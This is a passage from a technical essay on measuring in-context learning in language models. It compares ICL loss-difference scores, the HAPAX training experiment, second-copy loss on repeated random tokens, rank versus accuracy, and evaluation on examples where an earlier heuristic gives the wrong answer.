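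Another variant replaces the two positions with a whole curve. Olsson and colleagues took the derivative of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the position, which measures how much a model gains from a given percentage increase in context. The score is the area under that curve:

$$S = \int_{\ln 50}^{\ln 500} \left(-\frac{\partial \bar L}{\partial \ln t}\right) d(\ln t)$$

Going from token 50 to token 500 is about 3.3 doublings, so a score of 0.4 is an average gain of 0.12 nats per doubling. Plotting the derivative against both position and training time shows where in the text the gain occurs. Before the phase change, the loss largely stopped improving around token 50, but afterwards it kept improving well beyond that point. The jump in the score is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the two positions chosen.

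All these versions compare losses on different tokens. Position 50 of a web page may fall among headings and position 500 in running prose, and one may be harder to predict regardless of how the model uses context. A cleaner comparison would score the same token twice, once with the preceding 49 tokens as context and once with the preceding 499. This requires an extra run of the model on each text, but it removes differences in token difficulty.

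### The jump and the plateau

In Olsson and colleagues' models with more than one layer, the score was below 0.15 nats before the phase change. It rose to about 0.4 nats during the bump, then stayed nearly constant. The one-layer model's score never rose much.

Evidence besides timing also links the score to the induction circuit. Removing induction heads from the small models lowered the score, and in the small models without MLP layers (the layers that process each position separately), almost all of the score appeared to come from these heads. One-layer models also showed the rise in score when their architecture was changed to let them build the circuit.

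The score's constancy across model sizes is harder to explain. A two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model ended up with roughly the same score, although the larger model predicts far better at every position. To check whether their choice of positions was responsible, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the last token of the context (token 8,192) with the loss at various earlier positions. The scores still differed only slightly between models, and for some earlier positions the loss fell slightly more in the small models than in the large ones.

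According to Olsson and colleagues, large models gain nearly all of their advantage very early in the text, most of it in the first ten tokens. Larger models may know more about the world and so need less information from the context. After that, large and small models lower their loss by a similar amount. For example, a small model's loss might fall from 3.6 nats at token 50 to 3.2 at token 500, while a large model's falls from 2.6 to 2.2. Both score 0.4, but the large model has to improve on predictions that were already better. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this is in some sense more difficult in-context learning, which they say makes the constant score strange but no longer shocking.

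A flat score after the jump is therefore weak evidence that nothing new has formed. Improved general knowledge can lower the early loss more than the late loss, and better use of context can do the opposite, so the two effects can offset each other. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that much could change inside a model while its score stays the same, so they consider their case for induction heads stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

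### How far the text allows the loss to fall

A score of 0.4 nats is hard to judge without knowing what a perfect model would score. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, approach this question through information theory. If $Q$ is the true distribution of the text, then no model can have an expected loss at position $t$ below

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln Q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right]$$

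This is the uncertainty about the next token that remains for a reader who knows everything about how the text arises and has seen the preceding tokens. A real model's expected loss is $h_t + e_t$, where the excess $e_t$ is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones. It follows that

$$S = (h_{50} - h_{500}) + (e_{50} - e_{500})$$

The first bracket depends only on the text and is the baseline for the score. If the statistics of the text are the same at every position, $h_t$ can't rise as $t$ increases. A model of any architecture that learns to predict such text well will therefore improve with context wherever the text allows it. Riechers and colleagues conclude that successful next-token prediction necessarily produces in-context learning on text like the training data.

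The theory was tested on artificial sequences for which $h_t$ can be calculated exactly. As training went on, the transformers' loss approached the predicted curve at each position. The last column below gives the ICL score of a perfect model of each process.

| Process | Where context helps | Baseline for the ICL score |
|---|---|---|
| One biased coin, flipped repeatedly | nowhere | 0 |
| Binary sequence with no two 1s in a row | after one token | 0 |
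| Binary sequence that requires a memory of five tokens | within the first five tokens | 0 |
| Binary sequence with an even number of 1s between 0s | mostly within the first few tokens | almost 0 |
| Coin of unknown bias, drawn anew for each sequence | at every position, by ever smaller amounts | about 0.009 nats |

In the last process, a predictor must infer the coin's bias from the flips so far. If there are very many possible biases, its uncertainty exceeds the final level by about $1/(2t)$ nats at large $t$, which is 0.010 at token 50 and 0.001 at token 500. A model could do this perfectly and still score below 0.01. A low score can therefore occur because the text leaves little to learn after token 50, and scores on code, novels and web pages have different baselines.

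Nobody knows $h_t$ exactly for natural language, so researchers cannot subtract the baseline there. However, the near-constant score hints at the baseline's size. If larger models reduce $e_{50}$ and $e_{500}$ by about the same amount, the score stays about the same while the predictions improve. If that pattern held all the way to a perfect model, the baseline for the text that Olsson and colleagues used would equal the constant score, about 0.4 nats. This extrapolation could easily be wrong, but it is consistent with the small differences in score between models of very different sizes.

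Riechers and colleagues also built a toy version of the Dursley example. Each sequence consists mostly of filler words, with occasional mentions of either "Mr. Dursley" or "Mr. Wonka", but never both. A model can therefore predict the name only after its first mention. During training, the loss became lower at later positions than at earlier ones, and the loss at individual positions showed a bump like the one associated with induction heads.

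With only two names, however, a skip-trigram is enough, because an earlier "Wonka" makes "Wonka" more likely after "Mr." The bump therefore does not show that the model has built the general circuit.

### Better scores from worse predictions

The score is a difference, so it says nothing about the level of either loss. In this invented example, three quite different changes to the same model produce an identical rise:

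| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | ICL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Late predictions improve | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Early predictions get worse | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Both get worse, early ones more | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Both improve equally | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time and found that removing a head that was not an induction head usually raised the score, as though damaging the model made it better at learning from context. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or from the context. Damage to general knowledge hurts early predictions most, because later in the text the context can partly make up for it. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.3 nats at token 50 and by 0.1 at token 500, the score goes up by 0.2.

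Kapl and colleagues found a similar pattern in intact models. They compared three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. The ordinary dense model has 36 separate layers. The looped model runs one block of eight layers twice, so it applies 36 layers but has only 28 distinct ones. The depth-grown model starts with four layers and repeatedly duplicates a block of them until it has 36. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

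The looped and grown models both gained more from context than the dense model and were worse at predicting early tokens, especially the first eight. The looped model's loss stayed above the dense model's through the end of the 4,096-token context. The grown model's loss fell below the dense model's at around position 1,000. At token 500, the grown model had gained more from context but still predicted worse than the dense model.

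Those larger gains had some meaning, since both models also did better on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, at every number of worked examples that Kapl and colleagues tried, though the dense model had nearly caught up with the looped one at eight examples. But no one could tell from the gap between early-token and late-token loss alone whether the models were better at using late context or worse at predicting without it, so anyone reporting the gap should also report both losses.

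The score is most likely to mislead when something disturbs a training run. If a change of data or learning rate damages a model's stored knowledge of the world, the early loss may rise more than the late loss, and the score may jump without any new mechanism. A gain from a new mechanism should lower the late loss.

### The score and few-shot tasks

The score is a poor guide to a model's few-shot ability. According to Şahin and colleagues, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found that induction heads strongly influence the score of a fully trained model, but that the score does not correlate well with the model's performance on few-shot tasks. That performance depended more on function-vector heads.

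A function-vector head carries information about which task the examples demonstrate, such as "give the capital of this country". To find such heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the task is no longer clear. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Yin and Steinhardt found that many of these heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training. This might mean the induction circuit is a step towards them, but the evidence is correlational.

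Kapl and colleagues repeated the comparison on their three models. They replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of the heads with an average value, choosing either the strongest induction heads or the strongest function-vector heads and excluding any that were also among the top heads of the other kind. In all three models, disabling function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance on 19 tasks more, while disabling induction heads lowered the ICL score more. But disabling enough induction heads also hurt few-shot performance, particularly in the looped and grown models.

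Kapl and colleagues' measurements at each position help explain the difference. When they disabled 9% of the heads, the harm from losing function-vector heads leveled off early in the text, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing with position. The score subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so most of a constant effect cancels out, but a growing effect still shows. Function-vector heads can therefore matter a lot to a model's predictions but contribute little to its score.

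### Training a model without the reward for copying

These comparisons use finished models or trace one ordinary training run, in which many things happen at about the same time. Şahin and colleagues changed the training to test whether few-shot ability can develop without the jump in the score. They call their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text.

HAPAX leaves the text unchanged but ignores the loss on every token that an induction circuit could predict. A position $j$ counts as predictable if the same pair of tokens has already occurred in the context:

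$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1},x_i) = (x_{j-1},x_j) \text{ for some } i<j \,\}$$

Training then minimises the average loss over the remaining positions. The ignored tokens still serve as context for later predictions. A repeated word stays in the loss if it follows a different word than before, because an induction circuit would not predict it.

Şahin and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same data and from the same random seed, one in the ordinary way and one with HAPAX, which left out the loss on the 31.7% of tokens that copying could predict. They also trained two more pairs with other seeds, on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, and one pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models.

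A model that learns from fewer tokens might copy less just because it has had less training. As a control, a third model was trained for the first 5,000 steps while ignoring as many positions in each text as the HAPAX model did, but chosen at random. At step 5,000, the ordinary model correctly continued a repeated sequence of random tokens 93.7% of the time and the control 93.5%, but the HAPAX model did so only 13.3% of the time, so the difference clearly came from which positions were ignored.

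The ordinary model's ICL score jumped as usual. In the two additional runs it peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then settled at 0.42, close to the figures Olsson and colleagues reported for quite different models. The HAPAX models' scores did not jump. In the additional runs they stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then fell steadily below zero, which means these models predicted token 500 worse than token 50.

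A score below zero suggests that HAPAX does more than remove the reward for copying. When the current token has occurred before, the loss includes only continuations that differ from every earlier one. Copying is always wrong in those cases, so training discourages it. This is consistent with the validation losses at step 5,000, which were 3.76 nats for the HAPAX model, 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the control. If the whole difference from the ordinary model comes from copyable tokens, the HAPAX model's loss on them is about 3.4 nats higher per token, so it gives them about one thirtieth of the probability that the ordinary model does. Such tokens are presumably more common late in a text, so the late loss increases most.

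The few-shot results were very different. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 abstractive tasks, including translation, plurals and capital cities, with five worked examples in each prompt. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples by chance, and a model can answer correctly by copying it. The researchers therefore ran a second version of the test in which no example had the same answer as the question.

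| | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| 34 abstractive tasks, usual examples (1B) | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 34 abstractive tasks, answer excluded from examples (1B) | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Usual examples (2.8B) | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| Answer excluded (2.8B) | 18.4% | 30.3% |

With the usual examples, the 1-billion-parameter models differed significantly on 22 tasks, and the HAPAX model did better on 13 of them. When the examples excluded the answer, they differed significantly on 28 tasks, and the HAPAX model did better on 26. Part of that advantage comes from the design of the test, because repeating an answer from the examples is then always wrong. On sentiment classification, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, while the HAPAX model's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. Translation is a fairer comparison, since the answers rarely coincide and excluding them changed nothing. The HAPAX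 model translated correctly 6.1% of the time and the ordinary model 4.3%.

The timing shows even more clearly that the ICL score and abstractive ability are different things. In the additional runs, both kinds of model stayed below 3% on the stricter test until step 3,000, then improved together. The ordinary models' ICL scores had peaked 1,400 steps earlier, or almost 3 billion tokens earlier at the main run's batch size. The score jumped when the models had almost no abstractive ability and was flat while that ability developed.

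The experiment doesn't rule out that abstractive ability needs some induction heads, because HAPAX only weakened copying. At the end of training, accuracy on random repetition was 66% below the ordinary model's, and one of the 128 heads still had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. A weak circuit that forms gradually might be enough to support other abilities. A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored tokens that resemble an earlier match, such as "National" with and without a leading space. It reduced copying by 89%, but it ignored more than half of the training tokens, and average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9% with the usual examples. It is hard to know how much of that fall comes from weaker copying and how much from the lost training signal.

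Absolute accuracy was also low, and larger models may develop more demanding abilities differently. Still, these results are strong evidence that few-shot learning in general does not begin at the jump in the score. They do support the narrower claim that induction heads cause most of the fall in loss between token 50 and token 500, since that fall disappeared when copying did.

Şahin and colleagues first tried to prevent copying by penalising high prefix-matching scores during training. The scores fell, but the model could still repeat random sequences because its heads learned to read the information they needed from a neighbouring position. The loss on repeated sequences would have revealed this copying, which the prefix-matching score did not detect.

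### Choosing which positions to count

Şahin and colleagues propose computing the score only on texts where copying could predict neither token 50 nor token 500. On these texts, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's. The absence of a jump supports their conclusion that the usual jump comes mainly from copying.

The restriction discards some data. If copying could predict 10% of tokens at position 50 and 35% at position 500, and the two were independent, about 59% of the texts would remain. Averaging over windows of positions can make up for the lost data.

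A more serious difficulty is that an induction circuit makes predictions worse at some of the remaining positions. When a token's predecessor has appeared before, the rule keeps the token only if it is a new continuation, like "Potter" after a "Mrs" that was previously followed by something else. These new continuations probably become more common with position, since more words have already occurred by token 500. A new circuit could therefore lower the restricted score while another mechanism that forms at the same time raises it, leaving the curve flat. In line with this, the HAPAX model had lower losses than the ordinary model at both positions on the restricted texts.

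One remedy is to keep only positions where the preceding token is new to the context, because the basic circuit has nothing to match there. But by token 500, the tokens that are still new are unusual words, and what follows them may be harder to predict than what follows a new token at position 50. Scoring the same token with a short and a long context would help here too, as long as the preceding token is new in both.

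Restricting the positions also changes the baseline, because even a perfect predictor can get worse with context on a selected part of the data. Riechers and colleagues show this with a fair coin drawn from a bag that also holds biased ones. If the bag holds three coins that land heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, the best prediction before the first flip is 50% heads, which gives the fair coin a loss of 0.693 nats. After one head, the best prediction for the bag as a whole becomes 58% heads, and the expected loss on the fair coin rises to 0.707. So a negative score on selected tokens does not by itself show that a model uses context badly.

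The full and restricted scores are most useful when plotted together, along with the losses behind them. If the full score jumps, the late loss falls and the restricted score stays smooth, the model has most likely learned to copy. A jump in the restricted score would suggest something that exact copying cannot explain, such as matching similar words instead of identical ones. Şahin and colleagues also compute a version of the score that leaves out tokens predictable from similar earlier pairs, which can help distinguish similar-word matching from a mechanism that does not depend on matching.

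## Loss on repeated random tokens

In natural text, the loss on a token can fall for several reasons at once. Showing a model a sequence of random tokens twice removes most of them, because the first copy is unpredictable and only the first copy helps to predict the second. The test is the same at every checkpoint:

1. Draw $s$ tokens $r_1, \dots, r_s$ independently, giving every token in the vocabulary the same chance.
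2. Run the model on $r_1 \dots r_s\, r_1 \dots r_s$ and record the loss on each token.
3. Average the loss over the second copy, leaving out its first token.
4. Do the same for many other random sequences, reusing the same set at every checkpoint, and average the results.

The result is the second-copy loss:

$$L_{\text{second}} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=2}^{s} -\ln p(r_i \mid r_1,\dots,r_s,\,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

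Step 3 leaves out the first token of the repeat because nothing in the text before it shows that a repeat is about to begin. When $s$ is 50, including it would add about 0.2 nats to the score of a model that copied everything else perfectly. Aoyama and colleagues include it in their formula for accuracy, so such a model can reach at most 98%.

The prefix-matching score uses the same inputs but is computed from the attention weights, whereas this test needs only the output probabilities. Şahin and colleagues use sequences of 25 tokens and score only the last token of the second copy, which is probably the easiest to predict because the 24 tokens before it have already repeated. Plotting the loss at each position of the second copy would show whether a model copies after one matching token or needs a longer match.

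### What a model can achieve without the first copy

Suppose that a model ignores the first copy. Its prediction in the second copy can then depend only on the second-copy tokens it has already seen, which contain no information about the next one. Let $q(x)$ be the probability it gives to token $x$, and let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary. Since the next token is equally likely to be any of the $V$ tokens, the expected loss is

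$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_x -\ln q(x) \;\ge\; -\ln\left(\frac{1}{V}\sum_x q(x)\right) = \ln V$$

The inequality holds because $-\ln$ is convex, so the average of $-\ln q$ is at least $-\ln$ of the average $q$. The probabilities add up to 1, so their average is $1/V$. The model reaches the bound only by giving every token the same probability.

For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the bound is 10.8 nats. If the average loss over many sequences is clearly lower, the model must be using the first copy, because knowledge of language alone could not produce that result. The bound depends on the pool the tester draws from. For a pool of 1,000 common words, it is only 6.9 nats, since a model could guess that only common words will appear.

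Trained models usually have a loss above $\ln V$ on the first copy because their predictions are fitted to natural text. For example, a model that gives 99% of its probability to half of the vocabulary has an expected loss of 12.4 nats on random tokens. It could lower its second-copy loss from 12.4 to 10.8 nats by detecting that the text is random and spreading its probability evenly. The difference in loss between the two copies can therefore grow even if the model does no copying.

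A better comparison keeps the second half of the sequence and replaces the first half with unrelated random tokens. A model that ignores the first half has the same loss on the second half either way, and a model that only recognises random text has nearly the same loss. This comparison is also more sensitive than waiting for the loss to fall below $\ln V$, because a model can start copying while its second-copy loss is still above $\ln V$.

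A loss below $\ln V$ still does not show that the model has learned induction, because the simple copying heads that even one-layer models have could also lower the loss. With 50 random tokens, a model that divided its probability evenly among them would have a loss of $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats, without knowing anything about their order. If it also ruled out each token once it had reappeared, its average loss would be

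$$\frac{1}{49}\ln(49!) \approx 2.95 \text{ nats}$$

No rule that ignores the order of the first copy can do better on average, except in the rare sequences where a token occurs twice by chance. A fall from 10.8 nats to 4 could therefore come from a much simpler mechanism than the induction circuit. Shuffling the tokens of the second copy helps to distinguish the two, because it removes the advantage of induction but doesn't affect a rule that ignores order.

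### Loss, rank and accuracy

Researchers often report the rank of the correct token or the top-choice accuracy instead of the loss. The rank is the token's place when all tokens are sorted by probability, where the most probable token has rank 1. The top-choice accuracy is the share of positions where the correct token has rank 1.

Suppose a new mechanism raises the correct token's probability from 1 in 50,257 to 1%. The loss then falls from 10.8 to 4.6 nats, but the accuracy stays at zero if some other token has a probability of 2% at every position.

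| Probability of the correct token | Loss (nats) | Rank | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,257 | 10.8 | anywhere | almost always wrong |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,000 or better | usually wrong |
| 1% | 4.6 | 100 or better | often wrong |
| 60% | 0.5 | 1 | right |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1 | right |

The limits on rank follow from probabilities adding up to 1. If the correct token has rank $r$, at least $r$ tokens, counting itself, are at least as probable as it is, so its probability is at most $1/r$ and the loss is at least $\ln r$.

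Accuracy doesn't register early increases in the correct token's probability, before it becomes the top prediction, or later ones, such as from 60% to 99%. The mean rank shows early progress but is dominated by the worst predictions. If a model ranks the correct token first 90% of the time and around 25,000th otherwise, its mean rank is about 2,500. The loss responds to every change in the correct token's probability, though a few tokens given almost no probability can raise the average considerably. Reporting the median alongside the mean helps for both rank and loss.

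Aoyama and colleagues compared accuracy and mean rank with two measures of individual heads, the prefix-matching score and logit attribution. Logit attribution measures how much a head's output directly raises the score of the correct token relative to the other tokens in the sequence. In the run they plot, a 125-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 design, all four measures changed abruptly at around the same time. Mean rank changed with the two head measures, and accuracy rose slightly later. However, they write elsewhere that recall always improves after the head measures do, so mean rank may have changed only at approximately the same time as those measures. A short delay could also be missed if it fell between two checkpoints.

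In another of their runs, with batches of 512 texts, the model seemed never to learn the task when judged by accuracy, but its mean rank improved abruptly. Aoyama and colleagues also trained models on artificial text with controlled amounts of repetition. When there was barely enough repetition for induction heads to form, some models had strong heads by both measures but still had low accuracy.

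Onsets dated by mean rank seem less regular than those dated by accuracy. Aoyama and colleagues predicted onsets from batch size and context length, and in held-out models their predictions explained 59% to 89% of the variance for mean rank and 79% to 94% for accuracy. They did not compare either measure with the second-copy loss. The loss should respond early, as rank does, because it falls as soon as the correct token becomes more probable, even if another token is still more probable.

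### Other ways to copy a sequence

If $s$ is always 50, a model can repeat the sequence without matching tokens by copying the token 49 positions back. A model trained on ordinary text has little reason to learn to do so, but one trained on artificial sequences with a constant repeat distance might. Changing $s$ between sequences or putting a random number of unrelated tokens between the copies rules out this strategy. If there are 50 equally likely distances, any fixed look-back is right in only 2% of sequences.

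*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used a more demanding version. Each prompt contained 50 different random sequences, averaging 18 tokens each, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them. The test was whether the model continued with that sequence's last six tokens. The distance back to the right answer depends on which sequence is repeated, so the model can't succeed by always copying from the same distance. It also has to find the answer among about 900 tokens.

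Their 162-million-parameter models learned this task late. The ICL score settled at about 0.5 nats after 1.85 billion training tokens and the training loss stabilised after about 5 billion, but accuracy on the copying task was still low at 10 billion tokens and surged at 15 billion. They compare this to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises to new examples long after fitting its training data.

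The scoring may explain part of the delay. If the model has to get all six tokens right, and each is right 70% of the time independently of the others, only 12% of its answers are correct. At 95% per token, 74% are correct. A steady improvement on single tokens can therefore look like a sudden jump. The surge at 15 billion tokens is weak evidence about when the induction circuit first formed. The loss on the six tokens would have shown whether the improvement began earlier.

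Lv and colleagues also found that models trained with batches half or twice the usual size learned to copy after about the same number of updates, roughly 38,000. The runs therefore line up when plotted against updates but not against training tokens.

Other changes to the sequence separate other rules:

| Change | Example | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Varied length or gap | A B C, then unrelated tokens, then A B C | Fixed look-back fails, and induction works |
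| Shuffled segments | A B C D E F, then D E F A B C | Replaying the text from its start fails, and induction fails only where a segment begins |
| Single repeated pair | A B, then unrelated tokens, then A | Rules that need a longer match fail, and induction works |
| Conflicting continuations | X A B, then Y A C, then X A | Matching only A splits between B and C, and matching X A gives B |

The single repeated pair tests the basic rule most directly, because the model has only one match to use. In a long repeat, the accumulating matches can gradually raise the probability that the model copies.

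Conflicting continuations show how much of the context a model matches. If a model assigns probability 0.5 to both B and C, its loss on B is 0.69 nats. If it also uses the preceding X, the loss can approach zero. Swapping the two earlier phrases tests whether the model prefers the older or the more recent continuation.

In its analysis of copying errors, *Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?* (2025) counts how many tokens in each paragraph of artificial Latin-like text have one continuation and how many have several. One error it describes occurs at the word "am", which had appeared earlier with other continuations. An overall average of the second-copy loss can hide such errors, but averaging separately over the two kinds of token would reveal them.

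Scrambling one of several copies also shows how a model uses them. Saanum (2025) gave a language model a Shakespeare phrase repeated seven times and examined four of its induction heads. One attended mostly to the most recent copy, another mostly to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. When he scrambled the third copy, two of the heads largely stopped attending to it. The model's loss could therefore change little, even though a head that copied from the scrambled phrase would predict the wrong tokens.

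### Mechanisms that the test cannot tell apart

The form of induction that relies on position, which Olsson and colleagues call pointer arithmetic, occurs in GPT-2. In the sequence A B C A, an earlier head at the last position finds the previous A and copies its position, 1. A later head adds one, attends to position 2 and reads B. The usual circuit instead attends to the position marked "preceded by A". *Induction heads illustrated* explains that the two versions give the same result, though the pointer version seems to form less easily.

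Changing the length, gap or order of the segments does not distinguish these versions, since both find the earlier A wherever it is. The prefix-matching score is also high for both, because the later head attends to the same token. Conflicting continuations might help tell them apart, because the pointer version has to combine the positions of two earlier As, which could make it less accurate than the version that searches for two separate marks. Its mistakes might also fall on neighbours of the right token if nearby positions have similar representations. These are guesses about imperfect versions of the two circuits, and identifying the circuit reliably requires looking at the heads.

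Recurrent networks can copy without attention heads. They read text one token at a time and keep a state of fixed size, which could store the first copy and reproduce it. The second-copy loss still applies to them, although the prefix-matching score does not.

A fixed state limits how long a sequence the network can store. If the state holds $b$ bits, the average loss over the whole second copy satisfies

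$$\bar L \ge \ln V - \frac{b\ln 2}{s}$$

The second copy contains $s\ln V$ nats of uncertainty, and the state can remove at most $b\ln 2$ of them. Each random token from GPT-2's vocabulary takes 15.6 bits to store, so a state of 10,000 16-bit numbers can hold at most about 10,000 of them. If $s$ is 20,000, the average loss on the second copy must be at least 5.3 nats per token.

Real networks probably fail at much shorter lengths because they don't pack their state perfectly. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every earlier position, so this limit doesn't apply to it. Increasing $s$ can therefore help distinguish the two, although transformers can also get worse at finding the right token in a long text. Shuffling the segments also helps, because a network that recalls tokens from its state in their original order has to find its place again at each new segment.

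Some transformers also copy in ways that nobody has explained. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on highly repetitive artificial text in which each token was otherwise unrelated to the one before. These models had low prefix-matching scores but did well on accuracy and mean rank, and some of their heads scored highly on logit attribution. The researchers suggest that these heads might use a different mechanism. The output test detected copying that the prefix-matching score alone would have missed.

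### Repetition tests on open models

Aoyama and colleagues found that Pythia was the only open model family with checkpoints early enough to tell when the induction circuit forms. They dated the onsets of accuracy, mean rank and the head measures in a set of models that included six from Pythia, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Model size had no significant effect on the onset of any of these measures.

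*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports a signal in the public Pythia checkpoints. For finer timing, the researchers then trained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. They used sequences with repeated sections, and no two sequences had any tokens in common. Around each checkpoint, they varied the weights slightly and measured how the losses on different tokens rose and fell together.

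The losses on repeated tokens in different sequences became strongly correlated during training, even though the tokens were different. The correlation stayed low among non-repeated tokens and between repeated and non-repeated ones. This suggests that the model had begun to use the same internal parts for all the repeats, which a fall in second-copy loss alone would not show. The induction scores of the relevant heads began to rise just before the correlation did. The method requires access to the weights because it involves varying them.

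*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies a different repetition test to OLMo-2. The prompts contain either two labels used twice each or four labels used once each, with 30 prompts of each kind. The 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models already ranked the repeated label first at the earliest checkpoints tested, after 21 billion and 42 billion tokens respectively. Disabling 16 heads that respond to duplicate tokens removed this preference in the smaller model, changing its margin from +0.11 to −1.96.

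The smaller model took longer to learn when not to copy. At its first three checkpoints, it gave a label on 60% to 73% of the prompts where no label repeated, compared with 3% to 17% at its last three. The drop came between 315 billion and 839 billion tokens, long after copying had appeared. Each test had only 30 prompts, so the individual percentages are uncertain, but the difference between early and late checkpoints is large.

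Pythia-1.4B stayed at chance on this task at all six checkpoints tested. It may still be able to copy, because the task also requires a model to interpret the labels. The ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues trained with Pythia's settings learned to repeat random sequences. Repeating random tokens is a useful test partly because it depends less on other abilities.

Some mechanisms for retrieving information from context may form much later. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counts retrieval heads, which fetch specific information from elsewhere in the context, at 45 checkpoints of an OLMo-2 run. The count stayed near 100 until roughly 2 trillion training tokens, then rose to between 300 and 449. This is an internal measure from a single run, and its link to copying random tokens is unclear. Still, once a model copies short repeats almost perfectly, its second-copy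 loss has little room to fall and could not show a later change of this kind. A harder test, such as finding one of 50 sequences, leaves more room for improvement.

### Random tokens and natural text

Using random tokens makes the test clean, but *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that repeated random tokens are outside the training distribution. It also points out that defining induction heads by this behaviour differs from defining them by their mechanism. A head that copies random tokens may do other things in ordinary text, and the test may miss a mechanism that copies phrases in ordinary text.

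A test that uses only random tokens could miss concept induction heads, which copy whole words, because random tokens rarely form meaningful words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes these heads, which attend to the last token of a word, from token induction heads, which attend to the next token to copy. It tracks both kinds through the checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

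Drawing tokens uniformly also gives rare tokens the same weight as common ones, although rare tokens appear much less often in training. *How do induction heads actually work in transformers* argues that the vectors in real transformers are too small to carry the identities of arbitrary tokens without heavy compression. If so, induction works only approximately on arbitrary tokens, and the second-copy loss could stay well above zero even in a model that copies common words reliably.

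Repeating natural text avoids these problems but loses the clean bound. Şahin and colleagues tested their models on repeated 25-token passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy at first rose even in the model they had discouraged from copying. However, that model's peak accuracy was no higher than its early accuracy on passages it saw only once, so the rise came from better knowledge of language.

The remedy is again to compare the loss on the same tokens with and without a first copy. If a model's loss on a passage is 3.2 nats after unrelated text of the same length and 0.7 nats after an identical passage, repetition accounts for the 2.5-nat difference. But this difference still depends on how well the model knows the language, because copying can't lower the loss as much when it is already low.

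It is also possible to make random text more like natural text while keeping a known bound. If the tester draws each token independently with probability $P(x)$, a predictor that ignores the first copy cannot have an expected loss below the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x)$$

Setting $P$ to the tokens' natural frequencies makes common tokens common in the test too. The tester can also choose each token based on the previous one, using the bigram statistics of real text. Aoyama and colleagues generated training data this way, using a bigram table from natural text with an entropy of about 6.2 bits, or 4.3 nats, per token. Bigram statistics could not explain a loss clearly below 4.3 nats on a second copy of such text.

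## Loss on examples where the earlier heuristic gives the wrong answer

Random tokens make copying easy to recognise because earlier heuristics cannot predict them. In ordinary text, an earlier heuristic often gives the same answer as a newer mechanism. In a document about Barack Obama, the bigram rule and the induction circuit both predict "Obama" after the second "Barack", so a low loss on that token doesn't show which of them the model used. In a document about a man named Barack Levy, the bigram rule still predicts "Obama", while the induction circuit predicts "Levy".

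Only inputs on which two rules disagree can show which one a model follows. Let $h(x)$ be the heuristic's answer to input $x$, and $r(x)$ the correct rule's answer. The evaluation set then divides into heuristic-following examples, where $h(x) = r(x)$, and heuristic-breaking examples, where $h(x) \neq r(x)$. If a fraction $a$ of the examples follow the heuristic, the average loss is

$$\bar L = a\,L_{\text{follow}} + (1-a)\,L_{\text{break}}$$

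The test consists of tracking the two losses on the right separately from one checkpoint to the next.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, an early test set built on this principle. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. A model can often succeed by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This works for "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer", but it fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". HANS covers this heuristic and two narrower versions of it. For each, it has 5,000 examples where the heuristic gives the right answer and 5,000 where it gives the wrong one.

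McCoy and colleagues tested four fully trained models that scored well on the standard test set. The models were almost always right when the heuristic was, but when it was wrong, most of their accuracies were below 10%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Averaging the two halves would have given about 50%, which looks like guessing, whereas the separate scores show that the models behaved as if they were applying the heuristic consistently. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) therefore recommends always reporting both scores, after unintended shortcuts spoiled three of its artificial tasks.

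### How the loss on breaking examples rises and falls

Suppose a question has ten possible answers. A model that knows nothing gives each a probability of 0.1, so its loss is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. It then learns a heuristic that is right 56% of the time. It puts 90% of its probability on the heuristic's answer and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine.

When the heuristic is right, the loss is now 0.1 nats. When it is wrong, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.011, so the loss is 4.5 nats. The average loss has fallen by 0.3 nats to about 2.0 nats, while the loss on examples where the heuristic is wrong has almost doubled.

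In general, if there are $N$ possible answers and the model puts probability $c$ on the heuristic's answer,

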